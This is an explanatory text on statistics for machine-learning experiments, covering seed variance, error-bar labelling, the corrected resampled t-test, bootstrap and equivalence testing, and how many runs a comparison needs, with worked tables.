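Drawing new answers from a trained language model changes its score even when the questions stay the same. Deshmukh and colleagues found that resampling the answers of one trained network typically moved its score by about 0.006 on the larger tests, while scores from the three training seeds differed by up to 0.438 on the mathematics problems. An error bar over evaluation seeds therefore measures how much the score varies when the same network is evaluated again, and gives almost no information about how much it would vary with another training run. They use error bars over evaluation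 seeds and error bars over training seeds, and state which tables contain which.

Always choosing the most probable token doesn't fully remove evaluation noise. Evaluations run this way gave slightly different scores when repeated with identical prompts, because the software grouped requests differently each time. This changes the rounding, which occasionally changes the token chosen.

Reveron-Fonseca (2026) measured these sources separately in *Memory or a Clock?*. Software agents had to find and pick up a red ball in a small grid world that they could only partly see. Reveron-Fonseca trained 30 networks with memory and 30 without, using different seeds, tested every network on the same 64 maps, and then replayed all the tests three times with new random choices of action.

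Let $y_{smr}$ be 1 if the network from seed $s$ succeeds on map $m$ in replay $r$, and 0 otherwise. The model is

$$y_{smr}=\mu+a_s+b_m+(ab)_{sm}+e_{smr}.$$

Here $\mu$ is the overall success rate, $a_s$ is the difference that the training seed makes and $b_m$ the difference that the map makes. The term $(ab)_{sm}$ allows a network to be unusually good or bad on a particular map, and $e_{smr}$ is the noise between replays of the same network on the same map. The replays make it possible to tell the last two apart. For the agents without memory, the estimated variances were:

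| Source | Variance |
| --- | --- |
| Training seed | 0.0032 |
| Map | 0.0911 |
| Seed and map together | 0.0184 |
| Noise between replays | 0.1313 |

These are variances for single attempts, and averaging reduces them by different amounts. For an average over $n_s$ seeds, $n_m$ maps and $n_r$ replays,

$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar y)=\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{seed}}}{n_s}+\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{seed}\times\text{map}}}{n_s n_m}+\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{noise}}}{n_s n_m n_r}+\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{map}}}{n_m}.$$

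The last term applies only to claims about new maps. If the claim is about these 64 maps, it drops out, because every network met the same ones. Putting in the estimates gives the standard error of the average success rate, in percentage points:

| Seeds | Maps | Replays | These maps only | New maps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 64 | 1 | 2.4 | 4.4 |
| 10 | 64 | 3 | 2.0 | 4.3 |
| 30 | 64 | 1 | 1.4 | 4.0 |
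| No limit | 64 | 1 | 0 | 3.8 |

Tripling the number of seeds helps more than tripling the number of replays, because most of the measured difference between networks is real rather than noise from the replays. Neither helps much with claims about new maps; only testing on more maps would. In other fields too, a standard error over seeds on a fixed test set does not include the uncertainty from the choice of test cases, however many seeds there are.

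The share of variance that comes from evaluation noise depends on the score. Noise between replays made up 37% of the variance between seeds in the success rate above. Reveron-Fonseca also used a yes-or-no verdict on whether an agent had learned the task, based on two consecutive scores above a threshold. For the agents with memory, evaluation noise made up 76% of the variance in this verdict, and replaying the tests reversed it for 8 of the 30 networks. More replays therefore help much more with such a verdict than with a success rate.

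### The protocol of 20 random splits

Many papers on uncertainty in regression follow an experiment that Hernández-Lobato and Adams described in *Probabilistic Backpropagation for Scalable Learning of Bayesian Neural Networks* (2015). It uses ten public datasets, including the yacht data, and works as follows:

1. Split the data at random into 90% for training and 10% for testing.
2. Scale the inputs and the target to mean 0 and variance 1 on the training set.
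3. If the method has settings to tune, try 30 combinations on a validation set made from 20% of the training data.
4. Train a small network with one hidden layer for 40 passes over the training data.
5. Undo the scaling of the target and compute the root mean squared error and log likelihood on the test set.
6. Repeat everything 20 times and report the averages.

The largest datasets have fewer repetitions. The protein structure dataset has five, and the song release year dataset has one, so its results have no error bar.

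The variation over the 20 runs combines the effects of the split, the initial weights and any search for settings, which cannot be separated from these results. Any two training sets also share about 90% of their cases, and about 12% of the cases never appear in a test set. The 20 scores are therefore not independent, and an ordinary standard error can be too small for claims beyond the dataset (the next section gives a correction).

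#### How papers label the error bars

Hernández-Lobato and Adams label their error bars as standard errors. Gal and Ghahramani adopted the protocol and the label in *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation* (2015), but according to a footnote from October 2016, an earlier version overstated dropout's standard errors by a factor of 4.5. For example, it gave the standard error of the root mean squared error on Boston house prices as 0.85 instead of 0.19. Since 4.5 is about the square root of 20, the earlier figures were evidently standard deviations.

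The mistake spread to other papers. The table in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* lists three results for the Boston data side by side: 3.01 ± 0.18 for probabilistic backpropagation, 2.97 ± 0.85 for dropout and 3.28 ± 1.00 for the ensemble. The first error bar is a standard error and the second is a standard deviation. The third is probably a standard deviation too, because it is close to the standard deviation for probabilistic backpropagation, which is $0.18 \times \sqrt{20} \approx 0.80$. Without this conversion, probabilistic backpropagation looks several times more consistent than the other two methods, although its results varied about as much.

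*Bayesian Linear Regression on Deep Representations* (Moberg, Svensson and colleagues, 2019) labels every error bar as a standard error but gives dropout's NLL on the Boston data as 2.46 ± 0.25. The corrected error bar is 0.06. The paper's own method has an error bar of 0.04 in the same row, so dropout's result appears about six times less certain when the two are similar. Tohme and colleagues use dropout's corrected error bar of 0.19 but place it next to the ensemble's 1.00 under the heading "Std.", which most readers would take to mean standard deviation. Sluijterman and colleagues describe the protocol carefully but say that it reports standard deviations.

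Other papers, including *Prediction intervals for Deep Neural Networks* (2020), use the label as the original does. If an error bar on these datasets is unlabelled or doubtful, a reader can convert a published standard error to a standard deviation, as above, and check which of the two is closer to the error bar.

Even when correctly labelled, a standard error does not show how the results are distributed. On the Boston data, dropout had an average error of 2.97 but a median of 2.68, with the middle half of the runs between 2.45 and 3.35. A few bad splits pulled the average up, which the symmetrical ± 0.19 does not show.

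#### What these error bars leave out

In this protocol, all 20 runs train for the same length of time, so the error bar doesn't show how results vary with training length. Mukhoti, Stenetorp and Gal (2018), in *On the Importance of Strong Baselines in Bayesian Deep Learning*, found that two papers compared their own methods, trained until they stopped improving, with results from other methods that had been trained only briefly. One of the papers made this comparison with dropout. On the energy efficiency data, longer training alone reduced dropout's error from 1.66 ± 0.04 to 1.08 ± 0.03, and a better search for settings reduced it to 0.54 ± 0.06. The first reduction is more than eleven times its standard error. In the longer experiments, dropout matched or beat several newer methods.

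Differences between implementations can matter as much. Brach, Sick and Dürr (2020), in *Single Shot MC Dropout Approximation*, repeated the dropout experiment with the published protocol and 10,000 random passes per prediction. Their error on the Boston data, 3.14 ± 0.20, agrees well with the original 2.97 ± 0.19. On the yacht data, they got 2.93 ± 0.22, compared with the original 1.11 ± 0.09. New random splits could hardly explain a gap of almost eight standard errors, so something else must have differed, perhaps the software or the range of settings searched.

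### What a report should state

A reader can interpret an error bar only if the report gives:

- the number of runs, and whether they are new training runs or new evaluations of one trained model
- what changed between runs and what stayed fixed, including the split, the hyperparameters and the test cases
- whether the error bar is a standard deviation, a standard error or an interval, and how the authors calculated it
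- how many runs failed, why, and what happened to them
- the individual results, at least when there are few of them.

*Low-Rank Prompt Learning for Vision-Language Models with Fixed-Token Bases* (Tonoy, Ghiasvand and colleagues, 2026) states in a table caption that its figures are averages over three seeds with standard deviations. The caption also explains that the averages over seven datasets have no error bars because the spread would mostly reflect differences between the datasets, not between runs.

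Failed runs need care because failure can be related to the score. If unstable networks are more likely to crash, leaving them out makes the method look better than it is. In one of the comparisons by Deshmukh and colleagues, two of three runs ran out of memory, and the table lists the remaining one as 0.020 ± 0.000. A standard error from one run is undefined, so the zero wrongly suggests perfect precision, although a footnote explains what happened. Reveron-Fonseca set a rule in advance that any interruption would stop the whole series until someone repeated the run with the same seed. This happened twice, once because of a planned restart and once because memory ran low, and the partial results remain on file.

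Individual results can show differences between runs that an average hides. Deshmukh and colleagues also report an accuracy of 0.171 ± 0.171 over three runs of a reinforcement learning method. Accuracies cannot be negative, and three non-negative numbers have a standard error equal to their average only if two of them are zero. So one run must have scored about 0.51 and the other two almost zero, but a reader who looked only at the average might think the method worked a little every time. Few readers will do this calculation, so it would have been clearer to print all three scores.

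For the five runs in the earlier example, a complete statement could be: "The mean test NLL was 0.45 over five training runs (standard deviation 0.046, 95% t interval 0.39 to 0.51). Each run had new initial weights and a new data order, with the split and hyperparameters fixed. No run failed. The results were 0.42, 0.47, 0.39, 0.51 and 0.46."

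## How to compare two methods over repeated runs

Suppose a researcher trains methods A and B on the same five random splits of a dataset and gets these NLLs:

| Split | A | B | A − B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.42 | 0.38 | 0.04 |
| 2 | 0.61 | 0.55 | 0.06 |
| 3 | 0.35 | 0.34 | 0.01 |
| 4 | 0.78 | 0.71 | 0.07 |
| 5 | 0.54 | 0.52 | 0.02 |
| Mean | 0.54 | 0.50 | 0.04 |
| Standard error | 0.075 | 0.066 | 0.011 |

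The error bars of A and B overlap almost completely, yet B was better on every split. Split 4 was hard for both methods and split 3 was easy for both, and this shared variation disappears when one subtracts the scores:

$$\mathrm{Var}(A-B)=\mathrm{Var}(A)+\mathrm{Var}(B)-2\,\mathrm{Cov}(A,B).$$

Without the covariance term, the standard error of the difference would be 0.10, nine times as large. The researcher would get roughly this value by testing A and B on different splits.

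Checking whether error bars overlap is unreliable even for independent runs. If two independent averages have the same standard error, their difference has a standard error 1.4 times as large. The averages must therefore be about 2.8 standard errors apart for the difference to be significant at the 5% level, meaning that chance alone would produce such a gap less than 5% of the time. Bars of one standard error stop overlapping when the averages are two standard errors apart, before the difference is significant. The 95% confidence intervals overlap until the averages are 3.9 standard errors apart, so they can overlap even when the difference is significant. *Standard errors and confidence intervals in within-subjects designs* rounds the 2.8 to three and restricts the rule to separate groups with at least ten measurements each.

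Pairing helps only if the two runs share something that affects both scores. Sharing a data split usually helps, but sharing a seed may not, because two different networks turn the same seed into unrelated initial weights. Reveron-Fonseca trained the agents with and without memory on the same 30 seeds. Their average success rates were 84.0% and 58.9%, and the paired gap was 25.1 points, with a 95% interval from 20.8 to 29.5. That interval implies a standard error of about 2.2 points, the same as 30 unpaired runs of each agent would have given.

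The gap was large enough to be clear anyway. The agent with memory was ahead on 29 of the 30 seeds and tied on the other. Reveron-Fonseca also used a sign-flip test, which randomly flips the signs of the paired differences because each would be as likely to be negative as positive if the methods were equally good. None of 200,000 random assignments of signs produced an average gap as large as the real one. With only five pairs, there are 32 possible assignments, so the p-value can never fall below 2/32, or about 0.06. But a well-established gap can still have an unexpected cause. A memory-free network of the same size came within 3.3 points of the agent with memory when it received the current time step as an extra input.

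### Why repeated random splits are not independent

The standard error of 0.011 in the table is too small because all five splits reuse the same data. Each split uses 90% of the cases for training and 10% for testing, so the training sets overlap heavily, and each test case has a 10% chance of appearing in each of the other test sets. If the dataset happens to contain cases that suit B, they help B on many of the splits.

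Suppose each of $J$ paired differences has variance $\sigma^2$ and any two of them have correlation $\rho$. Their average $\bar d$ and sample variance $s^2$ then satisfy

$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar d)=\sigma^2\left(\rho+\frac{1-\rho}{J}\right),\qquad E[s^2]=\sigma^2(1-\rho).$$

More splits reduce only the second term in the brackets. The sample variance misses the shared part, because that part moves all the differences together. Dividing the first formula by the second shows that the right estimate of the variance of the mean difference is $s^2\left(\frac{1}{J}+\frac{\rho}{1-\rho}\right)$, not $s^2/J$.

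The correlation is unknown and hard to estimate. Nadeau and Bengio, in *Inference for the Generalization Error*, replace it with the share of the data used for testing, which gives

$$\mathrm{SE}=s\,\sqrt{\frac1J+\frac{n_{\text{test}}}{n_{\text{train}}}}.$$

For 20 splits at 90/10, the correction raises the square root from 0.224 to 0.401, which makes the standard error about 1.8 times as large. For 100 splits, it raises the square root from 0.100 to 0.348. The extra 80 splits reduce the corrected standard error by only 13%, while the uncorrected one falls by more than half. For the five splits in the table, the 95% interval for the difference runs from 0.01 to 0.07 without the correction and from just above 0 to 0.08 with it.

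The correction often changes the conclusion. A worked example in *Model validation in machine learning* (2026) has 50 paired differences with a mean of 0.025 and a standard deviation of 0.040. The ordinary test gives a p-value of 0.000055, and the corrected test gives 0.091.

Nadeau and Bengio tested their method by drawing 500 small datasets from a collection of letter images and comparing two simple classifiers on each. They set every test to reject a true hypothesis 10% of the time. The uncorrected test rejected true hypotheses much more often than that, while the corrected one stayed close to 10%.

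#### What the correction assumes

The correction assumes that the loss on a test case depends on the case and on the size of the training set, but not on which cases the training set contains. Two splits are then correlated only through the test cases they share. But overlapping training sets also produce similar models, which can raise the true correlation above the assumed one and make the corrected standard error too small. If a method's fit changes a lot from one training set to the next, its errors fall on different cases each time, and the corrected standard error is too large.

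*Crossing the Validation Crisis* (Eve, Varoquaux and Moreau, 2026) measures how much repeated splitting reduces the noise from a small test set. It expresses the reduction as how many times larger a single test set would have to be to reduce the noise equally. With 20% of the data used for testing, the assumption predicts a factor of 4.9 after 200 splits. On simulated data, the measured factor was 4.8 for ridge regression and 4.9 for an ensemble of decision trees, but 10 for a small neural network and 15 for a regression on random features. The assumption was therefore accurate for the stable methods and too pessimistic for the unstable ones. These figures are for the score of one method, not the difference between two.

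*Beyond Differences* (2026) tries to improve on the assumption by estimating the correlation separately for each dataset, pair of methods and metric, from the overlap of the test sets and of the training sets. *Non-normal Limits and Joint Calibration of Cross-fitted Heterogeneity Tests* (2026) studies a related procedure in which the correction can be too large or too small depending on the number of folds. It also notes that correcting the variance does not help if the average is not normally distributed. No perfect solution is available because no universal unbiased estimate of this variance exists, which Bengio and Grandvalet proved in 2004 (cited in *The Variance Brain Foundation Models Forgot*, 2026).

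The correction is unnecessary when every run draws a fresh sample, as in a simulation. It is also unnecessary when only the seed changes and the split stays fixed, but the conclusion then applies only to that split.

Even a corrected comparison applies only to the dataset it was run on. *When Does Combining Software-Effort Estimates Help?* (2026) applies the correction to 100 splits of each of four datasets, and adjusts its 20 tests because some would look significant by chance. It does not combine the four results into one estimate, because splitting a dataset repeatedly does not make it a sample of organisations.

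### How one bad run can dominate the average

A single run can dominate an average NLL, because the penalty for a confident mistake has no upper limit. Suppose five runs have NLLs of 0.41, 0.43, 0.40, 0.44 and 2.10. Their mean is 0.76, with a standard error of 0.34, and their median is 0.43. Without the last run, the mean would be 0.42, with a standard error of 0.01.

If each test set has 1,000 cases, the bad run has about 1,680 more total NLL than the others. Two errors of 41 stated standard deviations would account for this, since each adds $41^2/2\approx 840$. If the stated standard deviation on those cases was 0.02, each error was 0.82, less than one standard deviation of the target. Together they would raise the NMSE by about 0.001, so the failure would be hard to detect from the NMSE.

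Deleting the run would therefore remove the main thing that NLL can show and NMSE cannot. Someone who relies on a single network trained with this method may well get one like the fifth. It is better to sort the test cases by loss and look at the worst ones. They might be typing errors in the data, inputs far from the training data, or ordinary cases on which the model's variance collapsed. If the cause is a bug, the researcher should fix it and repeat all the runs of both methods, because repeating only the bad run gives one method a second chance.

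The median describes a typical run and should be reported alongside the mean. But it doesn't reflect how extreme the worst runs are. The median here would still be 0.43 if the last run had scored 200. The interquartile mean, which averages the middle half of the runs, has the same limitation. It became popular in reinforcement learning, where Henderson and co-authors showed in 2018 that results could change with the seed and with details of the code. In 2021 Agarwal and co-authors recommended the interquartile mean and interval estimates for experiments with few runs, as Reveron-Fonseca recounts.

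Taking the median over test cases, not runs, is worse because it rewards overconfidence. If the errors are Gaussian and the stated spread is $c$ times the true one, the median loss is a constant plus

$$\ln c+\frac{0.455}{2c^2},$$

where 0.455 is the median of a squared standard Gaussian variable. This is lowest at $c=0.67$, so a model could improve its score by stating a spread one third too small.

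Which method wins can depend on whether you compare their means or their typical runs. Eve and colleagues trained two language models, BERT and XLM-RoBERTa, to predict star ratings from 3,000 reviews. XLM-RoBERTa won on roughly 70% to 85% of single splits, but it occasionally failed to learn, so BERT had the slightly higher mean. BERT came first in 24% of repetitions when the comparison used a single split, and in 56% when it used the average of 20 splits. Someone who can test a network and discard it if it failed may prefer XLM-RoBERTa, but BERT may be the better choice if they have to use whatever network training produces.

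#### Bootstrap intervals

A bootstrap interval does not require the scores to be Gaussian. The method draws five runs from the five available, with replacement, computes their mean, repeats this thousands of times and takes the middle 95% of the means. For the runs above, this gives about 0.41 to 1.43. The t interval, −0.18 to 1.69, includes values far below any observed run.

But the bootstrap can only resample the runs that were done. If each run has a 20% chance of failing, there is a 33% chance that five runs include no failure, and the interval would then be misleadingly narrow. Even 20 runs without a failure are compatible with a failure rate of up to 14%.

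The bootstrap also gives intervals that are too narrow when there are only two or three runs. In simulations from *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments* (Knopov and Shvai, 2026), a 95% bootstrap interval with two runs per method contained the true difference only 73% to 84% of the time when the runs varied a lot and their errors on individual test cases were strongly correlated. Intervals made by resampling only the test cases contained it about 53% of the time, regardless of the number of runs.

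### Why "no significant difference" does not mean "equal"

A comparison can fail to reach significance because the methods are about equally good or because there are too few runs to detect a difference. *Beyond "Non-Significant" Results* (Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner, 2026) calls reporting such results as "no difference" one of the most widespread misinterpretations in the scientific literature.

Machine learning comparisons often use too few runs to detect a real difference. Yuan and Zobel (2025), in *Performance Consistency of Learning Methods for Information Retrieval Tasks*, trained five transformer models on text classification tasks with 100 seeds each. In 9 of 11 combinations of model and task, the standard deviation of the F1-score, an accuracy measure between 0 and 1, was above 0.075. Yet they found published papers that treated differences of 0.008 to 0.017 as improvements. With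 a standard deviation of 0.075, an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.02 requires about 220 independent runs of each method. Yuan and Zobel did not tune each model separately, which may have made training less stable than it would be with careful tuning.

To support a claim that two methods are equal for practical purposes, one needs a test that can reject a meaningful difference. Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, recommends choosing the smallest difference that would matter before collecting the data. Call this margin $\delta$. The procedure known as two one-sided tests (TOST) then checks two hypotheses:

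- that A's average score exceeds B's by at least $\delta$
- that B's average score exceeds A's by at least $\delta$.

If we reject both hypotheses at the 5% level, the methods are equivalent within the margin. This happens exactly when the 90% interval for the difference lies between $-\delta$ and $\delta$. The interval is 90% rather than 95% because each test puts its 5% in one tail.

The table shows this with a margin of 0.01 for four comparisons that Knopov and Shvai analysed. The first comparison uses a score for how well a model separates familiar from unfamiliar images, and the other three use accuracy.

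| Comparison | Runs | Difference | 90% interval | Conclusion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Two ways to train an energy-based image model | 2 per method | 0.0056 | −0.032 to 0.043 | Undecided |
| Two optimisers for a small image network | 10 pairs | −0.0002 | −0.0080 to 0.0077 | Equivalent |
| Two learning rates on MNLI, a large language test | 25 pairs | 0.0040 | 0.0028 to 0.0052 | Equivalent |
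| Two learning rates on RTE, a small language test | 25 pairs | 0.098 | 0.074 to 0.123 | Different |

An ordinary test would find no significant difference for either the energy-based model or the optimisers, but only the optimisers' data support a claim of equality. Results on MNLI differ significantly between the learning rates, but by too little to matter at this margin.

Halsey (2025), in *Saying 'no' with confidence*, lists alternatives, such as Bayes factors, for readers who want evidence that there is no effect at all. Such evidence is rarely what we need when comparing two training methods, because two different procedures will almost never have exactly the same average.

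### How many runs an equivalence claim needs

The comparison of energy-based models came from an earlier paper by Knopov, who trained each method twice and could not establish that the methods were equivalent. Knopov and Shvai calculated that with two runs per method and that much variation, the test had about a 3% chance of establishing equivalence even if the methods were equal.

They derived a formula for planning such experiments. If each method's score has a standard deviation of $\tau$ over runs and the two methods are exactly equal, an 80% chance of establishing equivalence needs about

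$$n\approx\frac{2\tau^2(1.645+1.282)^2}{\delta^2}\approx 17\,\frac{\tau^2}{\delta^2}$$

runs per method. For the energy-based model, $\tau$ was about 0.008, which gives 11 runs for a margin of 0.01. A refinement for small samples raises this to 12.

| Margin | Runs per method |
| --- | --- |
| 0.02 | 5 |
| 0.015 | 6 |
| 0.01 | 12 |
| 0.0075 | 21 |
| 0.005 | 45 |

The formula gives four runs for the widest margin, but Knopov and Shvai advise against using fewer than five. Halving the margin roughly quadruples the number of runs. More runs are also needed if the methods are not exactly equal. If the true difference were the observed 0.0056, a margin of 0.01 would need about 42 runs per method.

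Knopov and Shvai checked the formula on two public collections of trained networks. One contains 1,000 copies of a small image classifier that differ only in their seed, and the other contains 25 copies of BERT, each pretrained from a different seed. They repeatedly drew two groups from the 1,000 copies and measured how often the groups passed the test for equivalence when the true difference was zero. When the predicted chance was at least 20% and each group had at least five runs, the prediction was within 5 percentage points of the measured rate.

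The number of runs required varied widely between tasks. With a margin of one percentage point, the image classifier needs 33 runs per method, but BERT on RTE, where the standard deviation over seeds is 6 points, needs 636. Ten matched pairs of runs established that the two optimisers were equivalent, but only 4% of the possible sets of two pairs and 3% of the sets of three would have established this.

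The figure of 12 could really be anything from 4 to about 430, even under favourable assumptions, because two runs per method give only a rough estimate of $\tau$. Knopov and Shvai therefore recommend a pilot of four to six runs per method. But when they tried pilots of five on the image classifiers, two thirds led to experiments that were too small, and the chance of establishing equivalence was 60% to 66% instead of 80%. Using a cautious upper estimate of the variance raised that chance to between 78% and 80%, but required about one and a half times as many runs. The counts are also limited because the image classifiers are tiny, with an accuracy of 49%, and because the margin for the energy-based model was chosen only when the data were analysed.

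A more serious problem for NLL is that the procedure assumes averages over runs are roughly Gaussian, and Knopov and Shvai warn that rare failures break this assumption. If a method fails in one run out of 20, five runs will contain no failure 77% of the time, and the test may classify it as equivalent to a method that never fails. If a failure does occur, the formula gives an impractically large number of runs. The five NLLs that include the bad run have a standard deviation of 0.75, so a margin of 0.05 would need about 3,900 runs per method. It makes more sense to report how often each method fails and compare the remaining runs separately.

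### When a new seed reversed a comparison

In *Phantom Gains*, Xu, Yan and colleagues (2026) audited methods that train a language model on its own answers. They trained Qwen3-8B on mathematics problems using two of these methods. STaR keeps the answers that match the known solution, while majority voting keeps those that match the model's most common answer. They compared the methods by dividing the number of problems each trained model could no longer solve by the number it had newly learned to solve, so a lower ratio is better.

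| Training seed | STaR | Majority voting |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.70 | 0.55 |
| 1 | 0.74 | 1.53 |
| 2 | 0.45 | 1.33 |

STaR raised accuracy by 5.6 to 6.9 points on every seed. Majority voting raised it by 4.0 points on the original seed but lowered it by 2.8 and 1.0 points on the other two. With only the original seed, majority voting seemed to do less damage, but with either of the others it looked much worse than STaR.

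The additional seeds do not prove that STaR is better. The paired differences are −0.15, 0.79 and 0.88, with a mean of 0.51 and a standard error of 0.33, so the 95% interval runs from −0.9 to 1.9. Pooling the problems from the two later seeds gives a p-value of 0.0076, but Xu and colleagues do not rely on it because pooling ignores the variation between training runs. They conclude only that the result of majority voting depends heavily on the seed.

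Three seeds can be enough to detect a large difference. On problems from the AIME competition, Xu and colleagues compared majority voting with training on answers from a stronger model. Across three seeds, the stronger model's answers raised accuracy by 9.7, 16.2 and 15.1 points more than majority voting did, a mean difference of 13.7 points with a 95% interval from 5 to 22. They recommend at least three seeds, but small or inconsistent differences need more.

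### A worked results table

In this invented example, a researcher compares a single network that learns its variance with an ensemble of five such networks. Both use the same 20 random 90/10 splits, with new initial weights for each split. The researcher decided beforehand that an NMSE difference below 0.01 would not matter. The numbers in brackets are standard deviations over splits, and the differences are the ensemble's score minus the single network's.

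| Score | Single network | Ensemble | Paired difference | Corrected standard error | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| NMSE | 0.118 (0.024) | 0.115 (0.023) | −0.003 | 0.003 | −0.010 to 0.004 |
| NLL | 0.62 (0.26) | 0.41 (0.14) | −0.21 | 0.07 | −0.36 to −0.06 |
| Coverage of 95% intervals | 79% (4) | 87% (3) | 8 points | 1.2 points | 5.5 to 10.5 points |

The paired differences in NLL had a standard deviation of 0.18. Multiplying this by 0.401 gives the corrected standard error of 0.07, and multiplying that by 2.09, the t value for 19 degrees of freedom, gives the half-width of the interval. The median NLL was 0.57 for the single network and 0.39 for the ensemble. Both did worst on the same split, with NLLs of 1.48 for the single network and 0.80 for the ensemble.

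In plain sentences, the results are as follows:

"The two methods made about equally accurate predictions, with a mean squared error of about 12% of the target's variance. The 90% interval for the difference in NMSE runs from −0.009 to 0.003, so the methods are equivalent within the 0.01 margin we chose in advance.

"The ensemble's predictive distributions were better. Its NLL was 0.21 lower on average, so it typically gave the actual outcome a density about 23% higher. Better accuracy explains only about 0.01 of the 0.21 drop, so most of the gain comes from the predicted spread. The ensemble had the lower NLL on 18 of the 20 splits. We kept every run."

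"Both methods were overconfident. The 95% intervals contained 87% of outcomes with the ensemble and 79% with the single network. We have not tested whether rescaling the single network's spread would close the gap. These results are for new cases from the same source as this dataset and do not show how either method would perform on other data."
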